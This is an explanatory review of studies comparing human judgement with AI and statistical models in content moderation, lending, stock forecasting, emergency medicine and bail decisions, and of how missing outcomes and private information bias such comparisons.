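Liu, Lu and colleagues give an example input that includes the post and the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. It has no separate field for earlier replies or user reports. A reviewer rushing through a queue might not open the profile at all, so either the reviewer or the AI system could have more information.

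Meta gives an example in which the AI had the advantage. Its system stopped an account takeover after noticing a sign-in from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these on its own looks harmless to a reviewer. Policies are also long, and Meta's runs to about 26,000 words, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). Software can process the full text for every post, but a person has to work largely from memory.

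### Labels with and without the conversation

Several experiments have measured how people's judgments change when they see more than the post. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of annotators saw only a comment, while a separate group also saw the discussion title and the parent comment it replied to. Context may make some comments seem more toxic and others less, so the changes can partly cancel out in the total. Two groups could therefore flag the same number of comments but disagree about which ones.

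In preliminary tests, annotators who were shown more of the preceding conversation tended to ignore it completely. The researchers therefore showed them only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was more or less toxic than the comment being rated. An evaluator who gives reviewers the whole thread should check whether they read it.

Two later studies found that people judge fewer posts toxic when they can see the context. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared labels for 10,000 posts with and without the parent post. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), annotators labelled posts first without context and then with it. Most of the corrections changed "toxic" to "non-toxic", usually because the surrounding conversation was neutral or friendly. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in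 which context changed 5% of 250 labels, mostly from "non-toxic" to "toxic". The effect evidently depends on which posts the researchers choose, so a platform can't allow for missing context by subtracting a fixed percentage from its error rate.

Language models may use context differently from people. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. The reference standard was the majority view of workers who had seen each comment on its own. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker, judged against the others, wrongly flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the sentence when "they" replaced "you".

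The researchers then looked at how often toxic comments draw toxic replies. Human raters judged replies to toxic comments to be toxic 2.48 times as often as replies to other comments when they had not seen the parent comment, and 3.36 times as often when they had. For every language model in the study, showing the parent comment lowered the ratio. Giving people and AI the same thread is therefore a fair start to a comparison, but they won't necessarily read it the same way.

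These results come from crowd workers applying a short definition of toxicity, and trained moderators with a detailed policy might behave differently. The results still show why a single average can mislead. Replies often address someone directly, so a model that flags too many such posts, as Haiku did, would wrongly remove more posts in conversations than its overall error rate suggests.

### A comparison with Bluesky's moderators

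Majumdar and colleagues compared language models with the moderation service of the social network Bluesky. Software applies six of the service's nine main labels, mostly for sexual or graphic content, and human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. To set the reference standard, two of the researchers independently reviewed each post's text and images, and a third settled disagreements.

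Their most useful sample is 1,000 posts chosen at random, of which the researchers judged 27 to be unsafe:

| | Unsafe posts found | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5** | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| **Gemma 4** | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| **GPT-5.6** | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| **Bluesky's service** | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score that is high only if both are high. Gemini scored nearly three times as high as Bluesky's service. It found about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts but also flagged about 15 that the researchers considered safe. Bluesky's service flagged none wrongly. Which is better depends on whether a missed violation is worse than a wrongful flag. With only 27 unsafe posts, each one changes the share found by almost four percentage points.

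The study is good evidence that the models could find many violations that Bluesky misses. It is weaker evidence that they judge posts better than Bluesky's moderators, because a missing label may only mean that no moderator looked at the post. The moderators' detailed rules are also secret, so the researchers gave the models the rules of the automated labeling software.

Another sample contained 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and the researchers judged about 16% of them safe. Some of the labels on those posts were probably mistakes. Others may have been correct because of context that readers who saw only the post would miss, such as a run of hostile messages to one person.

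The models had their largest advantage over Bluesky's moderation service on 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones. The researchers judged 35% of these posts unsafe, and Gemini found 87% of the unsafe ones. Bluesky's service necessarily scored zero, because the researchers had chosen only posts it had left unlabelled. The result shows that Bluesky misses many violations, but not how its moderators and the models would compare if both reviewed the same posts.

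### Harms and mistakes that nobody sees

Moderation has the same selective labels problem as lending, because nobody can find out whether a removed post would have led to fraud or an attack. Platforms can learn more from posts that stay up, but much of the harm happens offline, where they can't measure it.

Some outcomes can be measured without a grader. Meta reports that its AI helped reduce user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. This is better evidence than agreement with a panel, because the people reporting had no part in the test. But it doesn't show whether the AI wrongly deleted fan pages and parodies, which would also reduce reports because users can't report a deleted account.

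Appeals can uncover wrongful removals, but many people never appeal, and people rarely appeal when their own rule-breaking posts are left up. The share of appeals that succeed also depends on who hears them. Suppose human reviewers and an AI each wrongly remove 100 posts, and users appeal 40 of each. People hear the appeals against the reviewers and restore 35 posts. Another AI hears the appeals against the first AI, repeats most of its mistakes and restores 10. Judged by restored posts, the AI appears to have made 71% fewer mistakes than the reviewers, although each made 100.

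Meta says that people make the final decision when someone appeals against the disabling of an account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban was often through more AI. Both could be true if few appeals reach a person. According to heise, the models were also trained partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals, which leave out everyone who accepted a wrongful removal or didn't know how to challenge it.

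### What Meta would need to publish

For outsiders to check the 13% and 10% claims, Meta would need to release:

- **The posts it tested.** This means how many there were, how it chose them, and whether people and AI judged the same ones. Results should be separate for each policy and language, since a gain on English-language spam says little about threats in Amharic.
- **Counts instead of percentages.** Readers need the number of violations found and missed, and of innocent posts removed, for each side.
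- **The people and the model.** Meta should say whether the reviewers were contractors or senior staff, how long they had for each post, and which version of the AI it tested.
- **What each side saw.** A screenshot of the reviewers' software and a sample of the AI's input would answer most questions about this.
- **How it decided who was right.** Graders should have the whole thread and account history without knowing whether a person or the AI made the decision. Meta should also report how often they disagreed with one another.
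- **Later checks on real decisions.** Graders should reread random samples of posts that each side removed or left up, including those nobody appealed.

Meta could protect users by letting the Oversight Board or another auditor read the posts in private and publish only the totals. As with the Dane County bail hearings, the auditor could tell which side made fewer errors from just the cases on which the reviewers and the AI disagreed. To confirm "13% fewer", the auditor would also need to reread a sample of the posts on which they agreed, because the percentage depends on the reviewers' total errors, including those the AI also made.

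## Finance: what loan officers and analysts know

Lenders can measure their losses from bad loans, which makes lending look easier to judge than moderation, but because of selective labels they see outcomes only for the loans they made. Loan officers have traditionally chosen those loans partly on *soft information*, which is knowledge that is hard to record on a form, such as how an applicant explains a bad year.

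### A model that passes its test

Suppose 1,000 shopkeepers each ask for a $10,000 loan. On paper, 600 of the applications look strong and 400 look weak. An officer interviews everyone, lends to those whose answers convince her and refuses the rest.

| | Approved | Defaults | Refused | Defaults if she had approved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong form** | 500 | 20 (4%) | 100 | 24 (24%) |
| **Weak form** | 150 | 12 (8%) | 250 | 90 (36%) |
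| **All** | 650 | 32 (4.9%) | 350 | 114 (32.6%) |

The lender never sees the last column. A developer trains a model on half of the approved loans and tests it on the other half. The model predicts default rates of 4% for applicants with strong forms and 8% for those with weak forms, which exactly match the rates in the test loans. For the 350 refused applicants, it predicts 24 defaults, but the true number is 114, nearly five times as many.

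Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $9,000 on each default, so it breaks even when 10% of loans default. Both of the model's predicted default rates are below 10%, so it approves everyone. The developer announces that the officer turned away 326 good customers and that lending to everyone she refused would have added $110,000 in profit, but those loans would actually have lost $790,000.

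The officer's loans earned $330,000. The best rule based only on the forms, lending to everyone with a strong one, would have earned $160,000. But she also refused 236 people who would have repaid.

### Reject inference

A traditional remedy is *reject inference*, in which lenders estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, then add these estimates to the data before building or testing a model.

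The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would default as often as approved applicants with the same form. The model already made that assumption, so the estimate for the shopkeepers is still 24 defaults. Other versions scale up the default rate seen among approved applicants, which Rambachan and colleagues describe as a coarse adjustment. If the lender doubled the rate, it would expect 48 defaults among the refused, still less than half the true number. The correction would still help, because the estimated default rate for all weak applications would rise from 8% to 13% and the model would stop approving them.

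The multiplier is difficult to choose. Here it should be 6 for strong forms and 4.5 for weak ones, but these values can't be determined from the approved loans because they depend on how well the officer judges people in interviews.

Lenders can also check how refused applicants handled other debts, such as whether they defaulted on a credit card. They then have to assume that card defaults predict loan defaults as well for refused applicants as for approved ones. That may be wrong, because another lender chose who got the card, perhaps using its own soft information, and someone who fell behind on an expensive card might have managed a cheaper loan.

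### Personal loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter, using 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The applicants who did not get a loan include some who turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor had made a better one. So the applicants had some private information that the bank's staff did not.

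The researchers tried a range of multipliers instead of choosing one. They assumed that applicants without a loan would have had at least the default rate of borrowers with the same recorded details, and at most that rate times the multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that private information made no difference.

They first examined an ordinary credit score they had trained on the loans the bank made. With a multiple of 1, its AUC was 0.637. When they allowed a multiple of up to 1.5, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575, not much better than chance, to 0.705. A lender that advertised only the 0.637 would leave out most of the uncertainty.

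The researchers also built a cautious score by assuming that applicants without a loan might be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants. Both scores approve the same number of people, so about 15% of the loans would go to someone else. The cautious score disadvantages applicants most when they resemble people the bank seldom lent to, because most outcomes for such people are missing. The difference between the scores shows how many decisions can depend on an assumption the bank can't check with its data, but it doesn't prove that those applicants are riskier.

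Some conclusions were more robust. The ordinary score's squared error, which measures the gap between predicted risks and actual outcomes, was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. That difference could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. But the predictions were apparently not on the same scale as real default rates, because the squared errors were around 0.14, while predicting no risk for anyone would have given an error of only 0.02 at the 2% default rate. AUC is the safer measure here because it depends only on how a score ranks people. It was nearly the same for the two groups (0.603 for higher incomes and 0.616 for lower ones).

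### Car loans: staff against an equation

A lender can avoid many of these assumptions by randomly assigning each application to a person or a machine. *Rise of the Machines: The Impact of Automated Underwriting* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies an American lender that did this. It reports 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% fewer defaults with machine underwriting, and makes one of the strongest current claims that software makes fewer costly lending errors than staff.

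Jansen and colleagues studied a lender that buys car loans from dealers, mostly for customers with poor credit. A dealer sends each application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. From 2013, the lender assigned applications at random to its staff or to software that made the whole decision. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced some 140,000 loans. The software's loans earned 29.1% of the amount invested, compared with 26.4% for the staff's, and defaulted less often (21.9% compared with 23.5%). Many loans were still running, so the researchers projected part of the profit. The results were similar for the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had ended.

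Random assignment gave both sides similar applicants, but each side then chose whom to bid for and at what price. The data leave out the applications each side refused, and staff could have reduced their default rate by refusing more people. But the two sides ended up with about the same number of loans, so the software did not get its lower default rate by lending much less.

The underwriters had little private information. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) explain in *Human vs. Machine*, an earlier draft, that underwriters looked at the applicant's credit score, income, job and past bankruptcies, along with details of the car. They dealt with the dealer instead of the buyer. Dealers sometimes passed on extra information that helped a customer get credit, but they weren't neutral sources because they wanted to sell cars. The result is therefore good evidence for replacing these underwriters,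 but much weaker evidence for replacing an officer who interviews applicants or knows their businesses.

The staff also worked under rules that the software didn't have to follow. The lender's guidelines sorted borrowers into tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the software used an equation that could account for small differences between borrowers. The staff also earned commission, which gave them a reason to win loans even at a poor price.

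The effect of these incentives was clearest near one of the lender's limits. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. The staff's loans clustered just below that limit, and the borrowers there were more likely to have been bankrupt. Among loans just under the limit, the software's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points (38%) lower than the staff's. People and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The lender might have got some of the benefit without automation by changing its tiers and how it paid its staff.

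"Costly" here means costly to the lender. The software charged customers an average of 0.44 percentage points more interest, on rates that were already around 19%. The comparison also doesn't count people either side turned away who would have repaid.

### Suppliers who could adjust the score

People who deal directly with borrowers may have more to contribute. Suppliers often lend to business customers by letting them pay some weeks after delivery. These suppliers see a customer's orders, sometimes visit its premises and may hear about its plans.

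*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 lenders that together had close to 500,000 customers. The lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network gave each customer a credit score and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider for raising or lowering that limit. These lenders were instructed to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

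Lenders with the slider moved credit between customers without extending more overall. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which suggests that they mostly had favorable information about customers the model had underrated. Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more for these lenders than for the others.

Almost all of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for publicly traded companies or for private companies that used Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The model may already have captured most of what the lenders knew about those customers, or the lenders may have known little that was useful.

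Discretion made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. These customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate agency, also fell by 1.2 points out of 100 relative to the comparison group. The lenders may have accepted this risk on purpose, because their total orders rose 68% more than those of lenders without the slider. Costello and colleagues had no order figures for individual customers, so they couldn't check whether the extra orders came from these customers. If they did, an evaluator who counted only late payments would treat a deliberate commercial choice as an error.

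The experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, rather than people with a machine. Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendations to some extent, and actual credit differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%. The outcomes cover only two months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Random assignment is still a major strength, because lenders who choose to rely on personal judgement usually differ from those who don't in many other ways.

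### A lender that brought its officers back

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system then made them alone until mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and an officer has made the decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, give two reasons for the return to officers. Regulators had capped the interest rate at 24%, which limited how much the lender could charge risky borrowers, and competition had pushed it to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more.

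The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit records and consumer spending. The officer reads its report, then spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. Officers' notes show that in these meetings they learn about the prospects of the business, whether relatives would help with repayments, why the applicant was in a lawsuit or had a strange month of cash flow, and whether an existing client had recommended the applicant.

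For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit under the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit under the AI's terms. Officers added to profit on average, mainly by changing the size of the loan. But results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. The researchers then looked at what was associated with better and worse decisions. Their figures, converted here into shares of the amount lent, are:

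| Associated with | Change in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| **Soft information in the officer's notes** | +0.2 to +0.5 percentage points |
| **Personal ties, weak monitoring or pressure to approve loans** | −0.6 to −1.0 points |
| **Distrust of the AI, or fatigue** | −0.2 to −1.4 points |

Each range covers several separate measures. The measure of personal ties, for example, was whether the officer and borrower came from the same home town, and one measure of fatigue was whether the officer made the decision at a peak hour. The losses from misused discretion could therefore easily equal the gains from soft information.

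In July 2024, the lender began including the quality of approved loans in officers' performance reviews. Afterward, soft information became more valuable and incentive problems did less damage. Fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage, possibly because officers had become more anxious about making mistakes.

These results have the selective labels problem too. The study includes only approved loans, so it leaves out applicants whom the AI would have accepted and an officer refused. It therefore underestimates the value of the interviews if they mainly helped officers spot bad risks, and overestimates that value if officers mainly turned away good customers. The researchers also had to estimate how borrowers would have behaved if their loans had been a different size or price, although their conclusions held under several methods.

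Loan officers have to write down what they learned and the reasons for their decisions, so some of the soft information ends up in a file that a later model could read. This might narrow the officers' advantage.

### Stock analysts and public information

Forecasts of share prices avoid the problem of missing outcomes. Next year's price will be known whatever an analyst forecasts, so evaluators can check every human and AI forecast against the same result.

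Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst to predict share prices 12 months ahead. The sample in a 2022 draft has 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 human analysts, covering 6,190 companies. The AI used company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, updated to just before each analyst's forecast. The researchers left out the analysts' forecasts so that the AI could not draw on them. The analysts could use all the public information and anything they had learned from years of following a company.

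The AI's forecast was closer to the actual price than the analysts' 54.5% of the time, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), an article by the researchers. That lead is small, but a portfolio that bet on the AI wherever it disagreed with the analysts earned 8% to 14% a year more than its risk would explain. The forecasts date from 2001 to 2018, and the AI used older methods than today's language models, so a current system might well do better.

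Much of the analysts' disadvantage came from bias, which may reflect their incentives or psychology, rather than a lack of knowledge. In the 2022 draft, where the AI's share of wins was slightly higher, the analysts' forecasts were closer than the AI's 44.2% of the time. The researchers trained another model to predict the bias in each analyst's forecast and remove it. The corrected forecasts beat the AI 48.2% of the time, closing about 69% of the gap to 50%.

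Analysts did best with small companies, rarely traded shares, and businesses whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents or brands. They also had an advantage with companies in financial trouble. In such cases, knowledge of the industry may matter more than published figures, and a model has fewer past examples to learn from. The AI did best when it had a lot of public information to process.

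Adding the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs raised the share of human forecasts it beat from 54.5% to 57.8%. The analysts therefore knew something useful that the AI hadn't extracted from its own data, even though it beat them on average. In the 2022 draft, the combined model also avoided 76% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32% of the AI's.

New data can also help the human analysts. During the study period, vendors began selling data on some companies, such as satellite images of shop car parks, which show how many customers a retailer has. Analysts who covered those companies then improved relative to the AI, which did not use the images. The gains were concentrated among analysts at brokerage firms that had hired AI specialists, so part of their advantage probably came from other software.

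## Testing whether the humans used information the model lacked

Private information biases a comparison only if people acted on it and it predicted the outcome. An evaluator can check both conditions with records of past decisions and outcomes, and can learn more if the records identify who made each decision.

### Identical records, different decisions

If two patients have identical records and a doctor admits only one of them, the records can't explain her choice. She may have chosen at random, or she may have noticed something the records left out. If the patients she admits turn out to need hospital care more often than the matching patients she sends home, she probably noticed something useful.

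Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the human errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human decisions but leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again, then repeat the coin tosses and the count many times.
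5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions had as few errors as the real ones.

The researchers look for evidence against the hypothesis *Y* ⫫ *Ŷ* | *X*, which means that once we know the record *X*, knowing the human decision *Ŷ* doesn't help us predict the outcome *Y*. If that were true, the real decisions would predict outcomes no better than the shuffled ones. If almost no shuffled set does as well, people were probably using information outside the record.

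Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates a patient's risk from nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted patients as having needed hospital care if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

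| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed hospital | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| **Admit if the score is above 1** | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| **Admit if the score is above 7** | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than either rule, mainly because they admitted so many people to avoid missing a dangerous bleed. The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes, which was true of 44 pairs. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42. The chance of doing that well by guessing is less than one in ten billion.

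The evidence that doctors knew something extra is therefore very strong, but the benefit was small. Random swapping would produce about 44 errors in those pairs, and the doctors made four, so their extra knowledge prevented about 40 errors among 2,000 patients.

People can add information even when a model predicts better than they do. In an example from the paper, the outcome is *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise, where *U* is private information. The model sees only *X* and uses its exact value. The expert sees both *X* and *U* but notices only whether each is above or below average. She may predict worse than the model because she handles *X* crudely, but her prediction still contains information about *U* that the model can't get from *X*.

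The bleeding study doesn't show that the doctors' knowledge was missing from the hospital's computers. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which may be recorded in the patient's file. A model with more inputs might have captured some of what the doctors knew.

A positive test result can also reflect the effect of a decision rather than knowledge. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as proof that a patient needed admission, but only admitted patients could get it. Someone whose bleeding stopped at home counted as healthy, although a specialist might have treated the same bleed in hospital. This problem is reduced because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment, and because the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the test to college advisers, whose actions are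 meant to change how students do. It points out that a positive result there could come from the advisers' private information, the effect of their help, or both.

The test is also harder when a model has many inputs, because few cases will have identical records. Cases that nearly match may differ in recorded details that people noticed. An evaluator can instead pair cases to which the model assigns the same risk, but people may then beat the shuffled decisions just by using the recorded facts better than the model did.

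### Who was right when they disagreed

Even if doctors know something useful, they may be wrong in many of the cases where they disagree with a model. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, checked this for heart attacks in 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors decided whom to test for a blocked artery, either by watching the heart under stress or by passing an instrument into the arteries. The researchers trained a model to predict, from information available when the patient arrived, whether a test would lead to treatment.

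Doctors tested some patients whose risk the model predicted to be low. If they had tested them because they looked ill, the tests should have found many blockages. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers estimate that 62% of all tests were in groups where testing cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

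Patients whom the model considered high-risk but doctors didn't test were harder to judge, because they had no test results. If the model's predictions were right, testing them would have found 2,738 blockages, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible and looked for information the model might lack. Some patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that was available to doctors but not to the model. Adding it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including every one of the highest-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested, which suggests that doctors had good reasons not to test some of them.

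The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days instead of relying on the model's predictions. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test if the risk of such events is above 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so most of them didn't need a test. But in the two highest-risk groups, which made up 0.9% of the untested, it was 8.3%. The hospital's records included events other than deaths only if patients returned to the same health system, so the true rate may have been higher.

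Doctors might have recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at patients who hadn't had an ECG, which doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble. In the highest-risk group, 4.3% of untested patients without an ECG had one of these events, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients. The difference suggests doctors' suspicions were partly right, but 4.3% is still more than twice the guideline threshold.

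These events don't prove that a test would have helped, since a high-risk patient can die of something else. For more direct evidence, the researchers compared shifts. A patient's chance of being tested depended partly on which staff were on duty at arrival, and patients were broadly similar across shifts. On average, shifts that tested more had no better results. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, however, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year, a drop of roughly 2.5 percentage points. This comparison assumes that the shifts didn't differ in other ways that affected survival, and it doesn't cover patients whom no shift would have tested.

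The study supports using a model to remind doctors about patients they might overlook, but not letting this model decide alone, because its predictions for untested patients were much too high. The same method would be difficult to use in lending or bail. If an untested heart patient later has a heart attack, it can still be recorded, but when a loan applicant is refused, no one can observe whether they would have defaulted.

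### Whether overrides help

When people see a model's recommendation before they decide, an evaluator can check whether their overrides improve on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* for 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age, charges and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

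A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she is stricter than its designers, which doesn't show how well she predicts. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been rearrested.

Nobody could observe what would have happened if the defendants a judge detained had been released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate these outcomes from other judges' decisions. If they had instead assumed the best and worst possible outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

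The researchers' main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate that this figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

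The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though given sampling error, the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

To find out what good judges did differently, the researchers formed a "high-skill" group. They couldn't rank individual judges precisely, so they included anyone whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, but the group did beat the algorithm on average. Its members overruled the algorithm about as often as other judges and had similar experience and political affiliations, but they were less likely to be former police officers.

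The two groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way. When Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from those facts, the high-skill judges did better than their model and the other judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that private information helped the high-skill judges and added noise to the others' decisions.

Some of that information was in a written report that the judges received but the algorithm didn't use in full. The less skilled judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted trouble particularly well. They gave too little weight to court officers' warnings about a defendant, which did predict trouble. After a hearing for someone accused of a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for defendants in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next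 four shifts. The high-skill judges showed no clear change. In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

The result depends on what judges were trying to achieve. A judge who accepts a higher risk so that a parent can keep a job will seem to predict badly. By law, judges in this city were supposed to consider only missed court dates and new crimes. The findings were similar when the researchers counted each separately or gave more weight to serious crimes.

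The judges also had less private information than readers might expect. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted under five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The study is therefore strong evidence against assuming that extra facts improve decisions, but weaker evidence about judges who question defendants at length. In Dane County, the judge made fewer wrong decisions than following the risk score alone would have produced.

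### Comparing individuals instead of averages

The bail study compared each judge with the algorithm separately. Many other studies combine everyone's decisions into a single human score, which can hide what individuals know.

A model that rates patients' risk flags those who score above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, it finds more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. The model's ROC curve shows the share of ill patients it finds for each share of healthy patients it flags. A person who flags the same share of healthy patients as the model but finds more of the ill ones lies above the curve.

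*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shows that every doctor can lie above the curve while the doctors' average lies below it. Suppose Dr Ames and Dr Burke each see 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones. Dr Ames rarely raises an alarm and Dr Burke often does.

| | Healthy patients flagged | Ill patients the doctor finds | Ill patients the model finds with as many false alarms |
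|---|---|---|---|
| **Dr Ames** | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| **Dr Burke** | 70 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| **Both together** | 80 of 200 | 148 of 200 | 164 of 200 |

Each doctor finds more ill patients than the model does when the model is set to flag the same share of healthy people as she does. But with a single cut-off for all 400 patients, the model finds 16 more ill people than the doctors do together, while flagging the same number of healthy people, 80.

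This happens because the accuracy curve bends. As a doctor raises more false alarms, each additional one comes with fewer correct alarms. Dr Burke finds few additional patients in exchange for the last 30 false alarms, while Dr Ames misses many patients she could have found by accepting 30 more. If *g* is the curve and *a* is a doctor's false-alarm rate, then by Jensen's inequality the average of *g*(*a*) is lower than *g* of the average *a* whenever the doctors' rates differ.

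The 16 extra patients would be a real gain if the hospital replaced both doctors with the model and a missed illness mattered equally for everyone. But the gain would come from using a consistent cut-off, and wouldn't show that the model knows more than the doctors. If the doctors agreed on a cut-off between their current ones, they might do better than the model.

Judging people individually requires many cases for each person. Feng and colleagues used records from free health checks for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy, in which doctors said whether the pregnancy would be risky. They studied the 584 doctors with more than 300 cases each. Some of these doctors flagged almost everyone as risky, and others flagged almost no one.

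A typical doctor had about 400 cases in the part of the data used for the comparison. Only about 5% of births were abnormal, so her detection rate depends on roughly 20 couples. If she flagged 28% of them, the average rate, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues allowed for this by replacing a doctor only if, at some cut-off, the model had a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate than every plausible estimate of hers. By this strict standard, the model beat 175 doctors, or 30%. A less cautious method raised the share to 46%. When the researchers replaced those 46% with the model and kept the other doctors, the detection rate in a separate set of cases rose by 47% and the false-alarm rate fell by 10%. The doctors they kept weren't necessarily better than the model, since some had too few cases to tell.

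Outcomes could again be misleading. If a doctor's warning led a couple to get treatment before the pregnancy, a healthy birth would make the correct warning look like a false alarm.

Comparing individuals also doesn't help if one person uses different cut-offs for different patients. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) gives the example of doctors who consider patients' wishes when deciding on a caesarean. Such a doctor can fall below the model's ROC curve even if she predicts the risks more accurately than the model. Feng and colleagues assume that each doctor applied one cut-off to all her patients, so their method can't distinguish poor prediction from a good reason to treat patients differently.

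### The case that private information is overrated

As *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur et al., 2024) recounts, people have known since at least the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts. One explanation is that people are inconsistent and react to irrelevant things. The paper cites a study which found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

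Experts may also pay too much attention to whatever stands out. In the heart study, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. A model with 49 variables best matched the doctors' decisions, but predicting the test results required 224 variables. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that experts' reasoning was too simple, whereas earlier critics had argued that it was too complicated. The difference may be that modern software can use many weak signals at once.

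Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. In one study, managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. In another, most departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, which may mean that some departures reflect expertise.

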